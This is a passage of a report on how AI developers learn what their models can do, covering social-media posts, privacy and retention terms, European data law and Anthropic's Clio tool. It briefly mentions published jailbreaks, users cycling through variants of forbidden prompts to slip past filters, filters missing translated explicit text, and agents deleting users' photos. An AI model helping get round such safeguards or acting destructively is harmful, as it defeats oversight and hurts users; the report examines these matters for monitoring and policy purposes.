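It can be easier to raise p, the share of posts that contain a real finding. If an employee follows a few hundred skilled users, and one in 50 of their posts contains a real finding, about two-thirds of the posts that the same classifier flags will be genuine. This may be why the personal habit of following such users works as well as it does, though the employee will miss the historian with 40 followers.

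Shaffer Shane and colleagues faced the same problem. They tested Claude Opus 4.6's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how often the process would wrongly accept a post from X. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include every kind of behaviour they were looking for, so real cases were far more common among them than on X. If the whole process wrongly accepted just one in 10,000 of the posts collected, an error rate too low for a test on 52 posts to detect, about 339 of the 895 accepted posts would be false positives.

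### How Claude Code got its plan mode

At least one technique seems to have reached a developer through posts. Some Claude Code users had been telling it to think an idea through and make a plan, but not to write code yet. Cherny noticed this one Sunday night while reading GitHub reports and Anthropic's internal feedback channel. He turned the habit into a feature called plan mode. The newsletter Product Tapas quotes him as saying he wrote it in 30 minutes.

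Cherny says CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, began in a similar way, with users already writing such files for themselves. Both are elicitation techniques that users worked out before Anthropic built them in. But Cherny tells these stories to show that a company should build what people are already trying to do, and he gives no measurement of how much either technique improves the model's work. He was reading colleagues' comments as well as GitHub, so it is unclear how much he learned from the public.

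Cherny also mentions someone who used Claude Code to recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive. That is closer to an unexpected ability, though he doesn't say how he heard of it or whether anyone at Anthropic tested it.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff publicly promoted a claim about a model's capabilities without checking it. The claim concerned the Erdős problems, a large collection of mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős, many of which are still unsolved.

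The claim grew as people passed it on. The first post said only that GPT-5 had found that someone had solved problem 339 two decades earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, described these results as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

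Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil could easily have checked by asking him, or by looking at the papers GPT-5 had found and their dates.

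GPT-5 had found papers that a specialist had missed, which is useful to any mathematician. The first post described this correctly, but by the third post it had become a claim about proving theorems. A developer that filed the claim under "new proofs" and then rejected it would also have lost the finding about literature search.

AI models have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, so a similar claim would now be believable. It would still need the same check, because a model can reproduce a published proof without citing it.

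### Who posts and who keeps quiet

People who post about AI are not typical users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that X leans towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and so probably over-represents coding agents compared with uses in healthcare, education or government. Brand24 (2026), which sells monitoring tools, found that 52% of mentions of Claude over two months were about Claude Code. Anthropic could therefore learn quickly from X about a new programming technique but learn almost nothing about what nurses or teachers have discovered.

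Dramatic posts also spread more widely. A post about an agent deleting someone's photographs gets shared more than one about an agent that has become reliable at reconciling accounts, even if the second matters more to the developer's estimate of what the model can do. Staff who rely on their feeds will see the dramatic kind repeatedly.

Businesses often can't post what they find because their transcripts contain confidential material. Some people publish jailbreaks to show off, but criminals who depend on one have an even stronger reason than businesses to stay silent, because they know the developer will try to block it as soon as it becomes public. Posts are therefore a poor guide to the most dangerous uses of a model.

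These biases also make trends hard to interpret. In the study of X, incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. The models may have become more likely to misbehave, but companies also released several more capable agents in those months, more people used them, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Public posts can't settle this because they don't show how many conversations passed without incident.

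### Access and the privacy of people who post

An employee can read Reddit in a browser, but collecting millions of posts usually requires the platform's permission. X and Reddit both charge for large-scale access and restrict what buyers may do with the data. OpenAI has had an agreement with Reddit since May 2024. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had taken Reddit users' posts to train models without permission. That dispute is about training, but it gives developers good reason to be careful about automated collection for any purpose.

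Developers have easier access to posts on their own services. The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a social feed inside ChatGPT, partly so that users could share how they solve problems with it. Such a feed would give OpenAI examples that users now post on X and Reddit, although people may be less frank on a site that the developer runs.

Someone who posts a screenshot has chosen to make it public, but may not expect a company to store and analyse it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the people in their study posted to draw attention to the behaviour. They removed names and user IDs before reviewing posts, and used only language models whose providers don't keep the inputs for training. But their paper gives the ID numbers of the posts it uses as examples, so readers can still find out who wrote any that are still online. Screenshots can also contain emails or files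 from other people who never agreed to have them posted or analysed.

A developer that wants to ask authors for transcripts can't remove their names so early. It could store the link between each post and its author separately, and delete it once the author has replied or a rerun has failed to reproduce the claimed result.

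## Which conversations a developer keeps and may read

People report or post only some of what they discover. Much of the rest may still be in the developer's logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered. Users' settings and customers' contracts determine how long the developer keeps this text and what it may do with it, and therefore whether anyone can find a discovery there.

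### Storing, analysing and training

Storing a conversation means keeping its text for some period. Analysing it means having staff or software examine the text, for example to look for misuse or to count what people use the model for. Training on it means using the text to change a model. A developer needs to store and analyse conversations to learn of a discovery, but it doesn't need to train on them.

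Users who opt out of training do not opt out of every use of their conversations. According to ConductAtlas's record of the changes to Anthropic's consumer privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may train on chats unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, it may use conversations that its safety systems flag or that the user sends as feedback. It may also research how people use Claude and publish aggregated findings.

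The opt-out covers only training, so it doesn't seem to prevent this research. But Anthropic was stricter in a 2026 research pilot, which took Claude Code sessions only from users who had allowed training, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

### What six companies' policies allow

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University compared the consumer privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They followed the links from each company's main policy and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that only users see. This gave them 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025.

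They sorted the contents by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. They did not use language models for this because they worried about errors.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot, and their table lists the company's practice as "Not Specified".

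All six companies also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review some chats for training. The companies typically excluded business customers' data from training by default, while consumers had to ask for this or couldn't get it.

The study describes what companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do. It also shows that the rules are hard to find, since OpenAI's were spread over at least six documents.

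### Anthropic's change of consumer terms

Anthropic used to be the exception. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), it trained on a consumer's chats only if the user opted in or reported them, or if its systems flagged them. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could go on using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, which is how the policy now works.

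If users allow training, Anthropic may keep their new and resumed chats for up to five years. Those who refuse stay on what the announcement called the "existing 30-day data retention period", but their chats may be kept for longer than a month. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, and gives no expiry date for chats the user doesn't delete.

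Five years of storage would let Anthropic search old conversations for a technique that it hears about late. But according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company removes the link to the user's ID before any review, as it does with feedback, and limits access to a few people involved in training. A researcher who studies capabilities may not be one of them, and without that link couldn't easily ask the user how the technique worked.

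### The terms for each kind of traffic

Businesses can use models in more ways than consumers can. They can buy a business version of the chatbot, connect their own software to the model through an API (the developer's programming interface), or rent the model through a cloud company such as Amazon. The table gives the latest published terms for the main routes. The entries for consumer ChatGPT and Gemini come from King and colleagues, so those terms may have changed since.

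| Traffic | How long the text exists | Training | When staff may read it | Aggregate analysis | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer, training allowed | Up to 5 years | Yes | Training work, feedback, enforcing usage rules | Yes | July 2026 |
| Claude, consumer, training refused | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Only flagged chats and feedback | Feedback, enforcing usage rules | Apparently yes | July 2026 |
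| ChatGPT, consumer | Indefinitely | Yes, unless the user opts out | Review for training | Yes | May 2025 |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months by default, 3 years if a reviewer has read it | Yes, by default | Review for training | Not covered by the study | May 2025 |
| Claude, business plans | Until the customer deletes it, then up to 30 days | Only feedback or with permission | Feedback, enforcing usage rules | If the contract permits | June 2026 |
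| Claude, direct API | Up to 30 days | Only feedback or with permission | Safety and security | If the contract permits | June 2026 |
| OpenAI, direct API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Only if the customer opts in | Enforcing usage rules | Not mentioned | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not stored | Only if the customer opts in | Only images flagged as possible child abuse | No stored text to analyse | November 2026 |
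| Newest Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | At least 30 days by default | Only with permission | Flagged content | Not mentioned | November 2026 |

These retention periods have exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows the company to keep flagged text for up to two years and the scores from its safety software for up to seven. Some API features also store text longer because they can't work otherwise. On OpenAI's API, for instance, a saved conversation stays until the customer deletes it.

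OpenAI's business plans resemble Anthropic's. In its response to the New York Times' demands for user data, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Enterprise administrators decide how long to keep their organisation's chats, and that it removes deleted chats within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. A court imposed such a requirement in the newspaper's copyright suit, ordering OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted.

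A developer that is allowed to store business text isn't necessarily allowed to search it for discoveries. OpenAI says on its API page that it keeps text for two purposes, to monitor for abuse and to run features that need saved data. Looking for clever uses of the model would serve neither purpose. Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research only if the contract permits it.

### Access through other companies' clouds

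When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the developer may see even less. According to a 2025 reply on Microsoft Q&A, Microsoft keeps prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days on its own systems, where OpenAI can't access them. If this is still true, OpenAI can't search those prompts, but the source is old and informal.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a setting that prevents it from storing a customer's text or sharing it with the model's developer. Claude models older than Fable 5 still work with this setting, but AWS required customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to choose a different one, called "provider_data_share". Anthropic has told customers that the retained data "stays in AWS". The setting's name and Anthropic's statement could both be accurate if Anthropic's systems can examine the text without moving it out of Amazon's cloud.

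### Compulsory retention for the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required customers who use its strongest models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors) to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even if they have a zero-data-retention contract. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* extended the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers who don't want retention can still use the older models.

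A developer may keep conversations because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that examines each request separately and then discards it can easily miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and the system records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

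The rule also kept Anthropic from getting some independent evidence about its model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports this and adds that many businesses declined to use the model.

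Anthropic has since softened the rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use Fable without retention in the meantime. In early December the 30-day requirement still applied to customers without such an exemption, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

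OpenAI has no such general rule. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the text stays on the customer's systems or in encrypted storage whose keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

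But OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep and read what its software flags if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

Neither company is likely to learn much from these systems about what its models can do. They are designed to detect harm, so a harmless discovery should not trigger an alert. Even when a dangerous ability triggers one, OpenAI learns only that something happened in a certain category, not which prompt produced it. To reproduce the result, it would have to ask the customer.

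### When the logs expire before the news

Suppose a customer first uses a new technique through the API on day 1, and someone describes it publicly on day 45. If the developer deletes text after 30 days, it can then search back only to about day 15, and the record of that first use is gone.

The developer may still find later uses of the technique. If the customer uses it at random times, on average once a month, there is about a 63% chance that they used it at least once in the last 30 days. If ten customers each use it that often, the developer is almost certain to have an example.

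The developer can't find out who used the technique first, how many customers had it by day 10, or whether anyone did harm with it in the first two weeks. It can still test whether the published technique works on the model.

If the first use had taken place in a consumer chat whose user had allowed training, Anthropic could still have the text years later. If Anthropic's safety software had flagged the request, the company could keep the text for up to two years. Under zero data retention, Anthropic would already not have had the text on day 2.

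A developer can avoid part of this loss by searching its logs regularly instead of waiting for news. A search on day 20 could have found the technique while the first example still existed, if the contract allowed the search and the software flagged the technique as unusual.

### Professional work in the least visible traffic

Developers may see the least of the work done by the users best placed to make valuable discoveries. Banks, hospitals and law firms employ many specialists and can afford to build good tools around a model, but they handle confidential information. Anthropic discussed its new safeguards with more than 100 business customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It found that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required retention of their conversations. Some must follow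 rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety.

Many professional discoveries therefore probably happen under zero data retention or in customers' own clouds. This is an inference, because no public figures show how much traffic runs on such terms or how many discoveries it contains. If, say, 10% of conversations ran under zero data retention but contained 30% of all discoveries, a developer that stored the other 90% could find at most 70% of the discoveries in its logs.

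Some professionals presumably use personal accounts for work, which would make their discoveries easier for the developer to see. Others may tell the developer's sales staff what they have found. When customers keep the logs themselves, as some banks plan to do with Claude, their staff could search the logs for new techniques and choose what to share. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a programme that asks customers to do this.

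## What data protection law allows

The law can forbid a search of users' chats even if the developer's privacy policy permits it. In Europe the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whenever a company handles personal data, meaning information about someone who could be identified. Chats usually qualify, because users write about their jobs, illnesses and families, and the developer usually knows which account each chat came from. Storing a chat, scanning it with software and letting an employee read it all count as "processing", so the developer must be able to justify each even if it never trains on the text.

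### A search of last month's chats

A developer searching past European chats for abilities that its own tests missed would have to leave out most business chats, because it normally handles these as a "processor", which may use the text only as the customer instructs.

The developer first needs one of the six legal bases listed in the GDPR. It could ask users for consent, but many wouldn't answer, and those who agreed could change their minds. It could instead claim a "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators agree on how to read the law, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and users' interests and rights must not outweigh it.

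A legitimate interest has to be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. "Finding dangerous abilities that our risk assessment missed, so that we can strengthen the safeguards" is much more precise than "improving our products". In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice didn't rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it. A search for hacking abilities is therefore easier to defend than a search for better ways to mark essays.

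To show that the search is necessary, the developer must explain why no less intrusive method would work as well. Regulators could point to bounties, interviews and feedback buttons as alternatives. The developer could reply that these bring in very few capability findings, which seems to be true.

The developer must also use no more data than it needs, a principle called data minimisation. Suppose it holds 100 million chats and wants to find any technique that appears in at least one chat in 100,000. A random sample of 300,000 chats has a 95% chance of containing an example, so it would be hard to justify searching the other 99.7 million. But if a technique appears in only ten of the chats, the same sample has about a 3% chance of including one. To reach 95%, the developer would have to search about 26 million chats, so searches for rarer techniques are harder to reconcile with data minimisation.

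The developer must also have a stated purpose. If it told users that it kept their chats only to provide the service and prevent abuse, it would have to show that searching them for product findings is compatible with those purposes. That depends on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the text is, how the search could affect users and what safeguards are in place. The GDPR's rules are looser for scientific research, but it is doubtful whether a company's private search would qualify. The EDPB published draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

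The developer then has to weigh its interest against those of its users. Much depends on what users could reasonably expect, and the EDPB warns that a sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish this. The developer can strengthen its case by replacing names with false ones, offering an unconditional opt-out, giving people time to object before it uses the data, and publishing its reasoning.

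Sensitive data are probably the weakest point in the developer's case. The GDPR prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions, sexuality and similar matters unless a narrow exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In the Meta case, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. If 1% of chats mention someone's health, a batch of 500 has a 99% chance of containing at least one such chat.

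The developer could first use software to remove such chats, but the software has to process them to recognise them, and it will miss some. It would also remove the medical conversations that would reveal a new medical ability. Asking for explicit consent wouldn't fully solve the problem, because users also write about relatives, patients and colleagues who haven't consented. The EDPB expressly excluded sensitive data from the analysis in its opinion, so developers have little guidance on how strictly regulators would apply the ban to chat logs.

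Finally, users have rights while the search is under way. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, a user can object on grounds based on their own situation, and the developer must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If a user is entitled to have a chat deleted, the developer must also delete any copy it made for the search. The developer can keep a finding that isn't about the user, such as "the model solves these problems better if it draws a table first". To find the chats of someone who objects, the developer would have to keep the link to account IDs until the search is over.

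### When the data are truly anonymous

None of these rules apply to anonymous data, so the developer could keep such data forever, search them for any purpose and share them. The developer may therefore want to anonymise the chats before searching them.

Opinion 28/2024 is of limited help here because its anonymity test applies to models, not chat logs. Under that test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out of it, by direct extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The EDPB's later *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are more useful because they cover data of all kinds, including summaries and statistics. They are still a draft. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

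Under the draft, a developer can't avoid needing a legal basis by anonymising chats, because anonymising personal data is itself processing. The developer needs a legal basis for that step, and an exception if the chats contain sensitive data. The EDPB presumes that the basis for the earlier processing also covers the anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purpose. A developer that collected chats to answer users' questions and now wants to study the model's abilities can't safely rely on that presumption.

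Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. A summary may be anonymous to an outside researcher but still be personal data for a developer that can trace it back to a stored chat. A summary can also reveal one person's data to someone who has other information. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. Someone who knows that there are six engineers, and that five of them earn €480,000 between them, can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

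The EDPB proposes three tests: whether anyone can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about that person. If none of these is possible, the data are anonymous; otherwise, they need further analysis. The anonymisation method must also work for everyone in the dataset, which is difficult for capability findings because the interesting cases are so unusual. For example, "A user got the model to read seventeenth-century Armenian tax records" contains no name, but it may fit only one person.

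### What regulators have acted on

The best-known actions against chatbot developers were not about studying users' conversations to learn what models can do. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed users, had no legal basis for using personal data in training, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding fuller notices and a form people could use to object to training on their data.

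The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The main grounds were training without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

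A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court found that Italy lacked jurisdiction over OpenAI. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main European base takes the lead. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but it was written the day after the annulment, and the court's full reasoning, published on 28 May, shows otherwise.

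The Garante also ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025. It had asked DeepSeek what data it collected, what its legal basis was, whether it used the data for training and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek had replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

South Korea's regulator came closest to addressing how developers handle logs. DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there in February 2025. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of prompts sent to a company affiliated with ByteDance. It told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The regulator objected to DeepSeek sending the prompts to another company without permission, not to analysing them.

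The Italian cases were mainly about training and notice, and the Korean case was mainly about transfers and notice. None of them decided whether a developer may search its own logs to learn what its model can do.

### The New York Times case

Data protection law encourages companies to delete chats, but an American copyright suit forced OpenAI to keep them. The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

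OpenAI said that it stored the preserved chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them, so they did not give the company a new archive to study.

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and the sample left out business, education and API customers. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

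ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those involving the publishers' work. European regulators would normally prefer a method like OpenAI's because it exposes fewer people's conversations. They also might not accept that removing identifying details makes the chats anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, companies should not describe data as "de-identified" if someone could still identify the people in it.

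The case gives developers a reason to store less, since any chat they keep may end up with an opponent's lawyers.

### Monitoring and data minimisation

Companies that sign Europe's code of practice commit to monitoring their models after release, but data minimisation still applies. A company can satisfy both, because minimisation only forbids collecting or keeping data it doesn't need. But it must decide how many chats it needs and how long to keep them, and monitoring gives it reasons to collect more and keep them longer, which minimisation discourages.

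The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR. A developer might argue that its duty to assess systemic risks creates a "legal obligation" to search chats, another of the GDPR's six legal bases. This argument looks weak, because the Act doesn't require developers to read chats and the code mentions log analysis only as an example. The duty should still help a developer show a legitimate interest in searching for dangerous abilities, but it gives little support to a search for harmless ones, which the code doesn't cover.

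No authority appears to have explained how much of its users' text a developer may examine to meet the code's commitments. Opinion 28/2024 predates the code, and the draft guidelines on anonymisation don't address the question. Regulators could settle the question, since the Commission and the EDPB have already drafted joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. Until they do, cautious developers may search less than the law allows, and others may search more at the risk that a regulator will object.

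### Proposed changes to European law

The Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. Another provision would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

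The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first opposed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described their compromise text of 15 April 2026. But on 21 October they agreed on a position that includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis. They kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

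In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to take protective measures, but noyb points out that these apply anyway. Its warning that companies would face "virtually no restrictions" seems exaggerated, because the rules on purpose and minimisation are in a separate part of the GDPR and would presumably remain. The change would make it easier to establish a legal basis for the search of last month's chats. It might also help with sensitive data, depending on the final wording.

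As of early December 2026, none of this was law, and developers still had to follow the existing rules. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

### The main American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and companies there don't usually need a legal basis to analyse their users' chats. They mainly have to keep their promises to users. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include telling users that their chats are private and then searching them, or quietly changing the terms for chats a company already holds.

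About twenty US states have their own privacy laws. California's, the closest to the GDPR, requires companies to tell people what they collect and why, limit their use of the data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and delete data on request, with exceptions. It also lets Californians restrict some uses of sensitive information. Separate federal laws protect medical records held by hospitals and insurers, and data that online services collect from children under 13. The medical rules generally don't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot about their own health. A developer could therefore search an American user's chat about an illness in cases where the GDPR would require explicit consent or another exception.

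## Finding patterns across many conversations

A developer's staff can't read millions of chats, even when the law and the developer's contracts let them search its logs. Software can sort the chats into groups and summarize for analysts what each group has in common. The best-documented tool of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

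### How Clio sorts conversations

An analyst begins with a sample of chats, usually a random one. To study a narrower subject, the analyst can first have a cheap language model answer a yes-or-no question about each chat, such as whether it is about an election, and keep only those that get a yes.

The model then extracts several attributes from each chat. Some are counts, such as the number of messages, and others are short answers to questions, such as what the user wanted the model to do. In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku wrote these answers in at most two sentences and left out all proper nouns, including names. Omitting them protects users, but it can remove the detail that makes a discovery interesting, such as the name of an ancient script.

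Next, another program turns each answer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. For example, "Fix a bug in a Python script" and "debug Python code" get similar vectors, while a request for a lasagne recipe gets a very different one.

Clio groups the vectors with k-means, a standard method in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, reassigns the vectors, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. In this way it tries to make the following total as small as possible:

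total = sum over all chats of (distance from the chat's vector to the centre of its group)²

Every chat goes into exactly one group, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. A larger number of groups, k, makes each group smaller and more specific. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, because someone running many fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would escape notice.

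A stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version) then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it to help identify what sets the cluster apart. It is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the cluster's summaries.

A large sample produces thousands of clusters, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next. In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

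Finally, analysts explore the clusters on a map or a tree and can colour them by language, growth or any other attribute. Outside safety investigations, they see only clusters above a minimum size and can't open the chats. An analyst looking for new abilities would probably start with small clusters that are growing fast.

### What the accuracy test measured

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real chats, so the researchers tested Clio on artificial ones. They had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 subjects, such as financial planning. Clio grouped the chats without being given their subjects and matched each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material,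 which may also have made the artificial chats worse.

They also compared 200 real chats with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long chats on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. If a user discovers something remarkable halfway through a long chat, the summary could omit it at this first step, and it would not appear in the results.

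The test is a poor measure of Clio's ability to find discoveries, because the artificial set had almost 1,000 chats per subject. If 20 of the 19,476 chats had contained a discovery and Clio had misplaced all of them, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The test also measured whether Clio identified a chat's topic, not what the model achieved in it. A chat in which Claude fails to prove a theorem has the same topic as one in which it unexpectedly succeeds, so even perfect sorting by topic would group them together. An analyst could instead ask Clio whether Claude solved the problem. But Anthropic has since warned that the paper's accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics, and that the paper didn't validate questions about the model's behaviour.

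Analysing conversations in bulk is fairly cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 chats cost $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising them, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per chat. A person who spent one minute on each chat would need almost 1,700 hours. Sessions with a coding agent can be far longer, and processing 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would have cost about $2,500.

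### Searching for the unexpected

Clio's designers wanted it to reveal uses and risks that nobody had thought to test for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop. Anthropic had tested the feature but knew it couldn't anticipate every problem, so it had Claude pick out chats in which the model was operating a computer and ran Clio on a large sample of them.

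Tamkin and colleagues report that safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards, understand possible harms and act against accounts that broke the rules. They don't name any clusters from this search or any ability it revealed. Anthropic may have learned a lot about what Claude could do with a computer, but the paper gives no evidence either way. They give more detail about a similar search before the 2024 American elections. The harmless clusters included explaining the political system, and most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules forbid.

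The paper says much more about everyday use. In a random sample of a million chats, over 10% were about building websites and mobile apps. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams, running role-playing games and modelling traffic. Anthropic may not have known how popular these uses were, but the abilities involved were already familiar.

The paper's clearest discoveries are failures of Anthropic's safety filters. For each cluster, the researchers compared how often the filters had flagged the chats with how worrying Claude rated them. Where the two disagreed, the researchers looked for a mistake. The filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

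A developer could search for capabilities in much the same way, by comparing how often the model seems to succeed in each cluster with its score on the developer's own tests in that field. If users got much better results than the tests predicted, staff would have a reason to find out how. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

### Why rare uses disappear

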